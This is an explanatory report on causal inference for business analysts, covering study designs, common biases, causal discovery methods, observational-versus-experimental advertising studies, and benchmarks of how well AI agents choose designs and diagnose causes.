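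Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, show that the parallel trends assumption depends on how the treated group was chosen and how outcomes move over time. If managers picked a country after one unlucky month, its results would tend to recover anyway, making the new checkout look more effective than it was. The analyst needs to ask the managers why they picked those countries. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) recommends plotting both groups over earlier periods and checking whether this comparison could have detected a difference large enough to matter. In a few weeks of noisy data, trends often look parallel when they are not.

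The design also assumes that customers don't react before the change happens, which *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) calls "no anticipation". If the retailer announces free delivery for next month, some customers will postpone their orders. Sales before the change will be unusually low, so the gain afterwards will look too large.

An instrumental variable is something that pushes people towards the action and affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose the retailer wants to know whether live chat with its staff leads to more orders. Customers who start a chat are probably keener to buy in the first place, so comparing them with everyone else is no use. But the website shows the chat button only when a member of staff is free. With the button showing, 10% of visitors use the chat and 5.3% of visitors order. With it hidden, nobody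 can chat and 5.0% order. The estimate is

(5.3% − 5.0%) / (10% − 0%) = 3 percentage points.

This is the effect on visitors who chat when they can, and it may not apply to others. The retailer must assume that moments with a free member of staff are otherwise like moments without one. They may not be, because staff get busy when the website has a fault. Any error in the difference in order rates grows tenfold when the retailer divides by 10%. If such faults alone reduce the order rate by 0.2 points, only 0.1 points of the difference comes from the chat, and the true effect is 1 point instead of 3.

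Regression discontinuity compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. Suppose customers who spend 500 in a year get gold status. Those who spent just over 500 spend an average of 560 the following year, and those who spent just under it spend 520. If the two groups are otherwise alike, gold status adds an average of 40. This assumption typically fails when customers know the rule. Some will place an extra order in December to reach 500, and these are likely to be the retailer's keenest customers. An unusually large number of customers just above the cutoff is a warning sign. Even a sound estimate applies only near the cutoff, so the chief executive can't use it to predict what would happen if she lowered the cutoff to 200.

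Agents can now choose among such methods themselves. *Causal MAS* (Bazgir, Habibdoust and colleagues, 2025) describes one that does, Causal-Copilot. But an agent can't determine from a table of orders why managers picked certain countries or why the chat button disappeared.

### When the outcome influences the action

Reverse causation means that the supposed outcome influenced the supposed cause. Advertising budgets are a common case because companies often set them in response to sales.

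*Naive analytics equilibrium* (2020) models a firm that raises its advertising after any period in which sales fall below a target. In the model, each extra unit of advertising adds one unit of sales. Sales also vary at random from period to period, with a standard deviation of 1. The firm estimates the effect of advertising from how much sales change when it raises or cuts its spending.

Suppose the firm switches between 0 and 1 unit of advertising. It raises spending only after bad periods and cuts it only after good ones, so regression to the mean exaggerates the effect both times. The model then gives

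estimate after a rise = 1 + φ(0)/Φ(0) ≈ 1.80

estimate after a cut = 1 + φ(1)/Φ(1) ≈ 1.29,

where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the probability of a value below the given point. The average is about 1.54, so the firm overestimates the effect by more than half.

Comparing average sales at the two levels of advertising would give the right answer here, because bad luck in the model lasts only one period. If slumps lasted for months, that comparison would fail too, because low sales and high advertising would occur together and advertising could appear to reduce sales.

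### Choosing the wrong cases or the wrong controls

Collider bias can enter through the choice of cases, before the analysis begins. Suppose the retailer has tried 100 suppliers, with 25 in each combination of cheap or expensive and reliable or unreliable. The purchasing team drops the 25 that are both expensive and unreliable. Among the other 75, half of the cheap suppliers are reliable, but all of the expensive ones are. An AI analyst given data only on current suppliers will find that higher prices go with better reliability, although price and reliability were unrelated among the original 100.

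Controlling for a collider, a factor that both the cause and the outcome influence, can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. In a simulation in *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, the true effect was 0.20, but the estimate was −0.19 when the analysis controlled for a collider.

A different mistake is to adjust for a consequence of the action. Suppose the retailer sends another email, this time to 1,000 randomly chosen customers, and compares them with 1,000 others. Of the emailed customers, 400 visit the website and 100 buy. Of the others, 200 visit and 50 buy. The email has raised the purchase rate from 5% to 10% by getting more people to visit the website. But an analyst who controls for website visits will find no effect, because a quarter of the visitors buy in both groups and nobody buys without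 visiting.

In the earlier example, splitting customers by loyalty correctly removed a false effect because loyalty came before the email. The same calculation removes a real effect when customers are split by visits, because the visits resulted from the email.

One factor can play both roles. Searches for a company's brand name reflect existing demand, so they are a confounder when a marketing team estimates the effect of search advertising. But brand advertising, such as a television campaign, also causes people to search for the name. Google's *Full-funnel MMM* describes how a single-stage model overstates the return on search advertising if it leaves brand searches out, and understates the return on brand advertising if it includes them. A finance director who uses one such model to divide the budget will get at least one of the two returns wrong.

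The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives a general rule against controlling for anything determined after the action. The rule is useful and easy to check when the records have dates, but it doesn't exclude every bad control.

*Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection* (Hünermund, Louw and Caspi, 2021) tested what happens when software chooses the control variables. The method, double machine learning, looks for variables that predict the action or the outcome, then adjusts for all of them. The simulations had 1,000 cases and 100 candidate variables, ten of which mattered. When those ten were true confounders, the method found them and estimated the action's effect well, unlike a simpler method that looked only for predictors of the outcome.

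In another version, the ten variables were colliders. Each shared one hidden cause with the action and another with the outcome, but influenced neither. Double machine learning selected them because they were closely correlated with the action, and it did worse than the simpler method. Such variables can exist before the action, so the textbook rule would allow them as controls. Hünermund and colleagues conclude that each control needs its own justification from knowledge of the subject. Justifying hundreds of columns this way is hard, and having to do so removes much of the benefit of automating the choice.

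### Missing comparisons, spillovers and change

Adjustment is impossible without comparable cases. If the retailer had emailed every loyal customer and no occasional ones, the table would contain no loyal customers who hadn't received the email. Regression software would usually still produce an estimate by assuming that some formula holds where there are no data.

Advertising often has this problem. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) notes that spending in different media tends to be highly correlated, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of each. If the retailer always raises its television and search budgets by 100,000 each before Christmas, and sales rise by 500,000, the records can't show how much each budget contributed to the increase. *Packaging Up Media Mix Modeling* (2024), which introduces the open-source modelling software Robyn, recommends regularly making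 planned changes to spending and recording them.

Most of these methods also assume that what happens to one customer doesn't affect another. Suppose the retailer has 100 lamps in stock and, without an email, two groups of customers would buy 50 each. If the retailer emails the first group, that group buys 70 and leaves only 30 for the second. The comparison shows a gain of 40 lamps, but total sales haven't changed. If customers instead forward a discount code to friends in the comparison group, sales rise there too, and the email looks less effective than it was.

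An estimate that was correct for one period may be wrong for the next. A retailer that measured the effect of emails before a cheaper competitor arrived can't assume customers will respond the same way afterwards. Managers may also cause the change themselves. If they see that a monthly discount works and start sending it every week, customers may learn to wait for it, and the old records contain no examples of that behavior.

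### How software proposes a causal graph

All of this requires someone to say which factors influence which. Causal discovery software tries to work this out from the data. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) describes the methods that do this by testing for conditional independence. Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, one provides no information about the other. In the first email example, the email and purchases are related overall but unrelated among equally loyal customers.

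The best-known of these methods is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It works as follows:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Test whether each pair is independent, first on its own and then given one other variable, given two, and so on. When a test finds independence, remove the line and note which variables the test held fixed.
3. Find each variable Z with lines to both X and Y, where X and Y have no line between them. If Z was not among the variables held fixed when that line was removed, Z must be a collider, so draw both arrows pointing into it.
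4. Add any other arrows needed to avoid creating further colliders or loops.

Given enough customers like those in the email table, the algorithm removes the line between the email and purchases. This leaves

email — loyalty — purchase.

Three graphs fit this result equally well:

- email ← loyalty → purchase
- email → loyalty → purchase
- email ← loyalty ← purchase

In the first graph, the email has no effect. In the second, the email makes customers loyal and loyal customers buy more, so emailing everyone instead of nobody would raise purchases by the full 12 points. In the third, buying makes customers loyal and loyal customers get emails, so the email again has no effect. Data on more customers would not show which graph is correct, because all three imply the same pattern in the data. But if the retailer recorded loyalty before it sent the email, the timing alone rules out the second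 graph.

The number of graphs that fit can be very large. In *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) explain that the number is small on average under the usual simplifying assumptions, but prove that the expected number can grow exponentially when the true graph has few arrows, when it may contain unmeasured confounders, or when it may contain loops. Loops are common in business. For example, advertising affects sales, and sales affect next month's advertising budget.

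Unmeasured confounders also lead the PC algorithm to draw false links. If the retailer never recorded loyalty, the algorithm finds that the email and purchases are related and keeps the line between them. A more cautious method, Fast Causal Inference, allows for hidden common causes. It marks each end of a line where it cannot determine whether an arrowhead belongs, and it would mark both ends of this one. That result correctly reflects the limits of the records, but it gives little help to a manager deciding whether to send the email.

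The tests themselves make errors. The algorithm removes a line whenever a test fails to find a relationship, even if the only reason is a shortage of data. Averin and colleagues give the formula for the most common test, Fisher's Z, with n observations and k variables held fixed:

test statistic = √(n − k − 3) × ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)].

Here r is the correlation between the two quantities after the other variables are held fixed. With a year of weekly figures, three variables held fixed and a true r of 0.3, the standard 5% test misses the relationship about 44% of the time. Wrongly removing one line can then lead to wrong arrows elsewhere, because later steps build on earlier ones.

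A causal relationship can also stay hidden no matter how much data there is. Suppose a discount brings in more orders but reduces the revenue from each, and the two effects on total revenue cancel exactly. The data will then show no relationship between the discount and total revenue, even though the discount affects it in two ways. The algorithm assumes that such cancellations don't happen.

### Results on real data

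*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) compared 18 discovery methods. FoundCause did best on simulated data without interventions, with an F1 score of 0.62. F1 is the accuracy measure that the Ant Group researchers used, applied here to arrows instead of segments. On 13 real datasets, covering subjects such as concrete strength, fuel consumption and ozone, FoundCause scored 0.21. The best score on the real data was 0.39, from a method that scored only 0.42 on the simulated data. A vendor's results on simulated data are therefore a poor guide to which product will work on a company's own records.

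The researchers scored the real datasets against published graphs, which came mostly from experts or experiments. Nobody has independently verified that these are the only correct graphs, so some low scores could reflect mistakes in those graphs.

True causes are easier to establish for rivers, because water flows downstream. For *CausalRivers*, Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues (2025) collected five years of readings, taken every 15 minutes, from more than 1,000 measuring stations in Germany. They scored each method on how well it ranked true links above false ones, where 0.5 is the score for finding nothing and 1 is perfect. For random groups of five stations, the best discovery method scored 0.80, compared with 0.75 for guessing that smaller rivers flow into larger ones.

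For chains of three stations, which resemble a fault passing through a business process, a version of that guess scored 0.81, higher than every discovery method. When the researchers removed a station that fed several others, creating a hidden confounder, the best score for the remaining five stations was 0.72. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported each method at its best settings, which a company couldn't identify without already knowing the answers.

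For *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built laboratory devices in which they could change each control and check what it affected. Two methods for estimating causes recovered the strong, simple effects of a lamp's settings on light sensors but did poorly on weak or nonlinear ones. A method for data recorded over time did about as well as random guessing on data from a wind tunnel, even though it was designed for that kind of data. Causes are harder to estimate from business metrics than from either device's data, because customers respond to prices, competitors and one another, and no one can list all the influences.

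### What more data can and cannot cure

More records reduce chance error, but they do not always make causal estimates more accurate. In simulations with 30 variables, Li and colleagues found that FoundCause's F1 score rose from 0.43 with 100 observations to 0.64 with 1,000. A further tenfold increase raised it only to 0.66, and two other methods got worse. In the river data, results were not reliably better with five years of records than with four weeks. One method scored 0.60 with the full record and 0.69 with a single dry month. Stein and colleagues point out that the time water takes to travel between stations varies with the amount of water, while many methods assume a fixed delay.

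When the comparison is wrong, more records make the wrong answer look more certain. In the email example, the true effect is zero, but the measured gap is 12 points. The 95% margin of error for that gap is about 3.5 points with 1,000 customers in each group and 0.35 points with 100,000 in each.

Extra columns are another matter. A column for loyalty would solve the problem in the email example, but a column for website visits would create one in the other. What helps depends on the failure:

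| Problem | Do more records of the same kind help? | What could help instead |
|---|---|---|
| Chance error | Yes | – |
| Unrecorded confounder | No | A good record of the confounder, or a randomised experiment |
| Reverse causation | No | Dates, and the rule managers used to choose the action |
| Selection on a collider | No | Records of the cases left out |
| Adjusting for a consequence | No | Removing that factor from the analysis |
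| No comparable cases | Only if the new records include some | Deliberately varying the action |
| Spillovers between customers | No | Comparing regions or groups that don't affect one another |
| Relationships that change | Recent records may; older ones can make it worse | Repeating the estimate after conditions change |
| Several graphs fit the data | No | Dates, knowledge of the business, or an experiment |

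## How observational estimates compare with randomised experiments

Managers who rely on observational data need to know how wrong the resulting estimates usually are. Researchers can measure this by estimating the same effect twice. They first run a randomised experiment, then set aside its control group and estimate the effect again from other records, as an analyst would without an experiment. Apart from chance error, the difference between the two estimates is the error of the observational method.

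### Advertising on Facebook

Facebook lets advertisers randomly split their target audience into a test group and a control group. People in the control group never see the campaign's ad. When it wins the auction for a space on their screen, Facebook shows them the runner-up's ad instead. People in the test group can see the ad, but some never do, for example because they don't log in during the campaign.

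Suppose the hypothetical retailer runs such a test. In the control group 1.00% of people place an order, and in the test group 1.04% do. If 80% of the test group saw the ad, its effect on those people was

(1.04% − 1.00%) / 80% = 0.05 percentage points.

This is the same division as in the live-chat example, but here the people who could see the ad were chosen at random. Those who saw it ordered at a rate of 1.25%, so without it they would have ordered at 1.20%. The relative increase, called the lift, is 0.05 / 1.20, or about 4%.

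Without a control group, the retailer could only compare people who saw the ad with people who didn't. On these figures, the people who didn't see it ordered at a rate of 0.20%, so the lift would appear to be 525%.

Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, explain why the two groups differ so much. People who spend more time online are more likely to see an ad and to buy something online. Facebook's software learns which people tend to buy and shows them the ad more often. Competing advertisers also outbid the campaign for certain people, which can raise or lower the estimate.

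The researchers studied 15 American ad campaigns from 2015, each with 2 million to 140 million users. They tried several forms of regression and matching, which compares people who saw the ad with similar people who didn't. These methods generally overestimated the effect of the ads but sometimes underestimated it considerably. In half of the campaigns, the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three across all methods.

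Better data and newer methods might have closed the gap. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested this on 663 experiments that began between November 2019 and March 2020. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including Facebook's own prediction of how likely that person was to respond to the ad. They used deep learning to run a form of matching and double machine learning, the method that Hünermund and colleagues tested on simulated data. Many advertisers tracked several outcomes, which gave 1,673 comparisons in all. The median lifts were:

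| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding a product to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying or registering | 5% | 24% | 64% |

These medians often understate the errors for individual campaigns, because some estimates were too high and others too low. For late steps, the median gap between the double machine learning estimate and the experimental lift was 57 percentage points. Among late-step outcomes with an experimental lift of around 4%, the middle half of the double machine learning estimates ran from −62% to +41%, so a manager can't correct such an estimate by dividing it by five.

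Some of this gap is chance error in the experiments, since about 40% of the late-step lifts were too small or too noisy to distinguish from zero. But chance can't explain most of it, because across all outcomes the double machine learning estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in about 75% of comparisons, and the matching estimate in about 89%.

In roughly four cases out of five, adjusting the data with double machine learning came closer to the experimental result than a plain comparison of people who had and hadn't seen the ad. Some error remained because much of what determined who saw an ad happened during each auction, and advertising platforms typically don't keep those details for later measurement. Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". In the 15-campaign study, the researchers had simulated how strong a missing factor would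 need to be to close the gap with the experimental results. For some campaigns, it had to explain more than all the recorded factors together. A more capable AI analyst working from the same records would lack the same information.

All three researchers in the larger study worked for Facebook or its owner, Meta, two of them part-time to get access to the data. Facebook offers the experiments that served as the benchmark, so it has an interest in their reputation. However, the study also found that common methods exaggerate the effect of Facebook's ads, which is inconvenient for the company.

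### What the gap does to a budget

Suppose people who saw the retailer's campaign placed 10,500 orders. The retailer earns 20 on each order before advertising costs, and the campaign cost 30,000. The retailer knows the number of orders but not how many it would have received anyway. If the lift is L, the number of extra orders is

10,500 × L / (1 + L).

The median lifts for late steps give very different results:

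| Source of the lift | Lift | Extra orders | Profit after advertising costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | 5% | 500 | −20,000 |
| Double machine learning | 24% | 2,032 | +10,600 |
| Matching | 64% | 4,098 | +52,000 |

Relying on either observational estimate, the chief executive would renew a campaign that loses 20,000 each time it runs. The medians come from many campaigns, so the gap for any single campaign could be much larger or smaller.

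An inaccurate estimate doesn't always lead to a bad decision. This campaign breaks even at 1,500 extra orders, a lift of about 17%. The observational estimates mislead the chief executive because they are above 17% while the true lift is below it. If the campaign had cost 8,000, all three estimates would have supported renewing it. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an advertiser might make the same decision with either kind of estimate, and they call for more research on how advertisers use them.

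Errors matter more when a company uses the estimates to divide its budget between campaigns. In the Facebook data, percentage errors were larger for remarketing, which targets people who have already dealt with the advertiser, than for campaigns aimed at new customers. If most of those errors are overestimates, a marketing team that follows the estimates will spend more on people who were likely to buy anyway.

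### Paid search at eBay

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports large experiments on eBay's search engine ads. According to Gordon and colleagues, the benchmark was a difference-in-differences comparison based on randomisation across 210 media markets. Randomly assigning the ads to markets means that the markets' underlying trends can differ only by chance, so the parallel trends assumption is much safer than in the retailer's checkout example.

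The experiments showed that the ads earned only a fraction of the return that non-experimental estimates suggested. People often search for a product because they are about to buy it, so some of those who click on an ad and then buy would have bought without it.

Ads on searches for eBay's own name were the extreme case. In the paper's supplement, Blake and colleagues report that total clicks to eBay from MSN, Microsoft's web portal, were 5.6% lower after eBay stopped buying these ads there. Because the season could also have affected traffic, the researchers used clicks from Google, where eBay was still buying such ads, as a comparison. They concluded that ads on the company's name had no measurable short-term benefit. A manager who compared only MSN clicks before and after the change might have concluded that the ads had been bringing in the lost traffic.

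For other searches, the ads did influence new and infrequent users. But most of the money went on ads for frequent users, whose purchases the ads didn't affect, and Blake and colleagues found that the average return was negative. A marketing director with the conventional estimates would have kept buying all the ads, and one who saw only the experimental average would have stopped buying any. The results by type of user suggest it would be better to pay only for ads that reach new and infrequent users, if the search engine allows it.

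### Job training and its reassessment

Economists have argued about how observational estimates compare with experimental ones since 1986, when Robert LaLonde used a job-training programme to test the observational methods of his day. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, retell the debate and reanalyse the data. The programme offered up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, chosen at random from the applicants. LaLonde's data on men covered 297 who received the training and 425 who didn't. According to the experiment, the training raised 1978 earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women.

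LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys. He tried seven regression models and several subsets of the surveys, as well as models meant to account for why people joined the programme. The regression estimates varied widely and were often large and negative, so the training appeared to reduce earnings. The people in the surveys were very different from the trainees. Men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with about $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other. Tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to identify the models whose estimates came close to the experiment's.

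In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more favourable conclusion. They studied a subset of the men whose 1974 earnings were also known, for whom the experimental effect was $1,794. They came close to that figure by comparing trainees only with similar men from the surveys.

Imbens and Xu applied several modern methods to the same subset. With the survey in which men had earned about $14,000, the unadjusted difference in earnings was −$8,497. After adjustment, every method gave a positive estimate, and several came close to the experimental estimate of $1,794. But with the other survey, the estimates for the same trainees ranged from $4 to $2,420.

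Imbens and Xu then removed people who had no close counterpart in the other group. This brought the methods' estimates closer together, but it didn't always make them right. With the second survey, all the estimates became negative, while the experiment gave +$306 for the people who remained. That sample was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. With LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacked earnings for 1974, most modern methods also gave similar estimates, most of them negative, although the experiment had found a gain.

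An AI analyst can easily run ten methods and report that they agree. Their agreement is weak evidence that the effect is real if all ten assume that the recorded factors account for every relevant difference between the groups.

Even when the estimated average effect was right, the estimates for different kinds of people were wrong. In the full data from the first survey, one method matched the experimental average closely, but its estimates for individual trainees ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data. More than a quarter of the trainees appeared to have lost money from the training. The experimental range is itself an estimate from a few hundred people, but the difference suggests that a retailer that personalises discounts could estimate their average effect correctly and still send them to the wrong customers.

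### Whether an analyst could have known beforehand

One way to check an estimate without an experiment is a placebo test, which applies the same method to an outcome that the action can't have affected. In the retailer's first email example, the analyst could estimate the email's "effect" on orders placed in the month before anyone received it, where the true effect is zero. If loyal customers also ordered more in that earlier month, the plain comparison would show a large effect, revealing that the two groups differed from the start.

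Imbens and Xu ran this test on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The experimental data correctly showed an effect close to zero. Every observational method showed a large negative effect, even with the first survey, where the same methods had estimated the effect on 1978 earnings fairly well. An analyst using that survey would therefore have had good reason to distrust an estimate that was close to the truth.

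A failed placebo test doesn't prove that the main estimate is wrong. To run the test, Imbens and Xu had to stop adjusting for earnings and employment in 1975. The failure might mean only that these were important confounders, which the main analysis did adjust for. It might also mean that something unrecorded, such as perseverance, influenced both who joined the programme and what they earned. The women's data are hard to interpret for the same reason. Many estimates based on the second survey were close to the experimental result, though often imprecise, but a placebo test failed there too. Imbens and Xu think the successes with the first survey may have given researchers a "false sense of confidence".

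One observational study of lottery winners passed its placebo tests. Chance played a large part in who won how much, and the researchers knew what each person had earned in six earlier years. These are good conditions for an observational estimate, but there was no separate experiment to confirm the result.

In the Facebook studies, Gordon and colleagues found that observational estimates had smaller percentage errors under some conditions that an analyst could check in advance. Errors were smaller when a campaign targeted new customers and when few people would have bought without the ad. They also tended to be smaller when the audience was large and many people in it had not seen the ad, which left more people to compare with. Even in these conditions, the average error remained high. Estimates from double machine learning were statistically indistinguishable from the experimental results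 in about a quarter of all comparisons, but some of these may have been too imprecise to show a difference. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2016), an earlier report on 12 Facebook campaigns, concluded that observational methods sometimes came close to the experimental results but that it was difficult to predict when.

Detailed records of how the ads reached people may be a better sign that an observational estimate is accurate. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer describe a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built his own system for bidding on ads and so had a record of each bid. His observational method accurately recovered the result of a randomised experiment. This is only one study, but it supports the view that the Facebook estimates failed for lack of the right data. An analyst can check whether such records exist before starting.

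### How far the findings apply outside advertising

The size of the Facebook errors doesn't carry over directly to prices, customer retention or product changes. The experiments came from large American advertisers that had chosen to run them, and their ads usually had small effects on purchases. Existing differences between customers can easily outweigh a small effect. Suppose the people a retailer targets would have bought 10% more often than others even without the ad. An ad with a true lift of 5% would then appear to have one of 15.5% (1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155), about three times the true lift. With the same 10% difference, a website change with a true lift of 50% would appear to have one of 65%, only 1.3 times the true lift.

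The same kind of error can occur outside advertising, though its size may differ. When software picks people because of how they are likely to behave, those people will differ from everyone else whether or not the action works. The error can go in either direction. If the retailer sends discounts to customers who seem likely to leave, many will leave anyway, and the discount will look less effective than it is. In their 2018 paper, Gordon and colleagues predicted that such problems would spread as companies adopted machine learning for pricing, promotions and stock control, but their experiments tested only advertising.

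Unlike a Facebook advertiser, a retailer that sends its own discounts can record the score, rule and date behind every offer. But these records don't help if the rule gives the discount to all similar customers, leaving none for comparison.

*Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (2025) describes a system at LinkedIn that recommends actions to sales staff. Because a randomised test was difficult, the researchers used difference-in-differences. They compared staff in North America who had access to the recommendations with staff elsewhere who didn't, from six months before the launch to six months after. They report that the main sales metric improved by almost 60%.

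The paper presents this result under the heading "Online Experiment", although the recommendations were not randomly assigned. Any other change that affected sales only in North America during those months would be counted as an effect of the system. The true effect could be larger or smaller than 60%, and the Facebook studies can't be used to correct the estimate, because they measured what happens when software selects individual people, not when a company selects a region.

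## How often AI agents find the right cause

In the advertising and job-training studies, researchers chose each comparison. When a company uses an AI analyst, the software chooses the data and method and interprets the results.

An agent can make mistakes in the research design or in the calculation. A colleague can find a calculation error, such as a country missing from the table, by reading the code. A design error is harder to spot because the code still runs correctly. For example, the agent might overlook the hypothetical retailer's weakening demand in the countries with the new checkout.

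### Choosing a research design

Sawarni and colleagues built CausalReasoningBenchmark to score design and calculation separately. It contains 174 questions about 139 datasets from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. For each question, the agent receives the data and a description of the columns. It must name the broad strategy, such as difference-in-differences, specify the details, including the action, the outcome and the control variables, and then estimate the effect.

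The researchers tested GPT-5.3, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. It chose the right strategy for 81% of the questions but got every part of the design right for only 38%. The results varied widely between strategies:

| Strategy | Questions | Right strategy | Fully correct design | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 94% | 60% | 10% |
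| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 95% | 11% | 21% |
| Adjustment for recorded factors | 40 | 40% | 30% | 4% |
| Instrumental variable | 22 | 86% | 36% | 50% |

The most common error, found in 42 of the 108 incorrect designs, was leaving out necessary controls. For a question about gender quotas in parliaments and public health spending, GPT-5.3 used no controls, although the reference design required five earlier characteristics of each country. In ten cases it added controls that would bias the estimate, such as consequences of the action.

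GPT-5.3 also overlooked useful sources of chance variation. One study of how growing up with sisters affects men's views on gender roles used the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random, as an instrumental variable. GPT-5.3 identified the cause and the outcome correctly but adjusted only for recorded factors. An agent at the retailer would make the same mistake if it compared customers who used live chat with those who didn't and ignored the times when the chat button was hidden.

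The 38% score is strict. In 28 of the regression discontinuity questions, GPT-5.3 chose the right strategy but gave the effect the wrong technical name, which may not matter to a manager. Accepting those 28 designs would raise the score to 54% if they had no other faults, but many incorrect designs had several. Another 24 failures came from one textbook example about home visits to families, which the model mistook for a randomised experiment. Excluding those 24, it chose the right strategy 94% of the time and got the full design right 44% of the time.

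The estimates were better than the designs. The median error was 13.5%, and only two of the 174 estimates were statistically significant in the opposite direction from the reference result. But in about one in five cases, the agent and the reference analysis disagreed on whether the effect was distinguishable from zero, which is often the first thing a manager wants to know.

These questions were also clearer than most business questions. Sawarni and colleagues selected papers with a clear and defensible design, and each question named the effect to estimate. But they accepted only one design per question, so the agent may have lost marks for choosing reasonable alternatives.

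### Finding a cause by experiment

An agent asked "Why did revenue fall?" has to decide which effect to estimate. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) set agents a problem closer to this one. In ACED-REPAIR, one part of their benchmark, the output of a simulated production system has dropped, and the agent must find the cause and recommend a fix. The systems, which the researchers call worlds, include greenhouses, data centres and hospital wards.

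Each world has about 25 controls the agent can change and 26 signals it can measure. The agent can run 15 experiments. In each one, it either records 400 units as they currently run or changes some controls on a new batch of 400. It can also analyse the results in Python.

In one greenhouse, the irrigation system runs about 12 times a day, but the best rate is about 26. This causes a hidden nutrient problem that damages the leaves. Three treatments relieve the damage without fixing the cause. Canopy temperature varies with yield only because both depend on when the crop was planted. Correcting the irrigation raises a typical unit's yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

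The researchers score a fix by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

benefit = (output with the agent's fix − output with no fix) / (output with the best fix − output with no fix).

A fix passes if the benefit is at least 90%, which in the greenhouse means a yield of about 1,005. The agent must also explain the cause by naming a signal that reveals the hidden problem, the signals that are misleadingly correlated with output, and the direction in which each effective control works. The explanation passes with a score of 80%.

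OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got both the fix and the explanation right in 43% of worlds, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in 32%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored below 4%. These figures come from 54 worlds, and the three leading models attempted each one three times.

More of the fixes worked than these figures suggest, because many came with a faulty explanation. The share of working fixes depended heavily on the causal structure of the world:

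| What makes the cause hard to find | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true cause is hidden, and only one setting affects it | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| One control improves the reported figure but not the real output | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| The right control works only within a certain range | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| A confounder makes a harmless factor look like the cause | 61% | 61% | 53% |
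| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| The records leave out some cases selectively | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| The records suggest moving a control in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| All worlds | 53% | 44% | 36% |

The Claude figures come from 540 worlds, 60 per structure. The GPT figures come from six worlds per structure, so a score of 6% means one success in 18 attempts.

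All three models almost always failed when there were two independent causes. Suppose the new checkout caused half of the retailer's 8% fall in revenue and a higher delivery fee caused the other half. An agent that finds only the checkout problem will recommend a fix that recovers half the loss. The chief executive may then conclude that the diagnosis was wrong and reverse a correct decision.

The subgroup result is harder to interpret because those worlds also contained a second cause. In three of them, Claude worked out exactly which units to treat but left out the fix for the other cause. The near-zero scores therefore show that agents are unreliable when a subgroup effect and another cause occur together, which could easily happen in a company with many kinds of customer. Agents may still be able to detect a subgroup effect that occurs alone.

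Chen and colleagues also traced where each investigation failed. Most failures came from not running the right experiment. In their first runs, the GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the right direction in about 90% of worlds, but tried a working combination and dose in only about half. Claude tested an effective control on its own in 59% of worlds, and got the directions right in 44%. Across all models, agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time.

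Only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation. A manager who sees the fix work will probably believe the explanation too. For example, restoring the old checkout might bring back the retailer's orders even though the agent blamed slow pages and the real fault was rejected cards. The company may then speed up the pages and relaunch the new checkout with the same fault.

### A simple script and the value of experience

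A short script that used no language model did nearly as well as the best agent at finding fixes. It measured the system once and ranked the settings by their correlation with output. It then tested the top three in both directions and adjusted the dose of the best one or two. The script fixed 51% of the worlds, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. On the larger set, it fixed 53%, compared with 36% for Claude. But it never fixed a world from the last two structures in the table, and it explained causes poorly.

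The script succeeded because it tested possible causes. It used correlation only to shortlist them, which is also a sensible way to use a root-cause message. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the agents, because the script kept all its data in memory, while each agent had to rely on its own notes and on code to recall earlier results. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the full history of its work, its fix rate rose from 50% to 65%.

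Chen and colleagues also assigned causal roles to the controls at random. Irrigation might be the cause in one greenhouse and have no effect in another, so knowledge of greenhouses didn't help and agents couldn't succeed with a plausible story alone. The scores could therefore be too low for familiar problems, where background knowledge helps. An agent at the retailer can reasonably treat a checkout that rejects cards as a likelier cause than the colour of the packaging.

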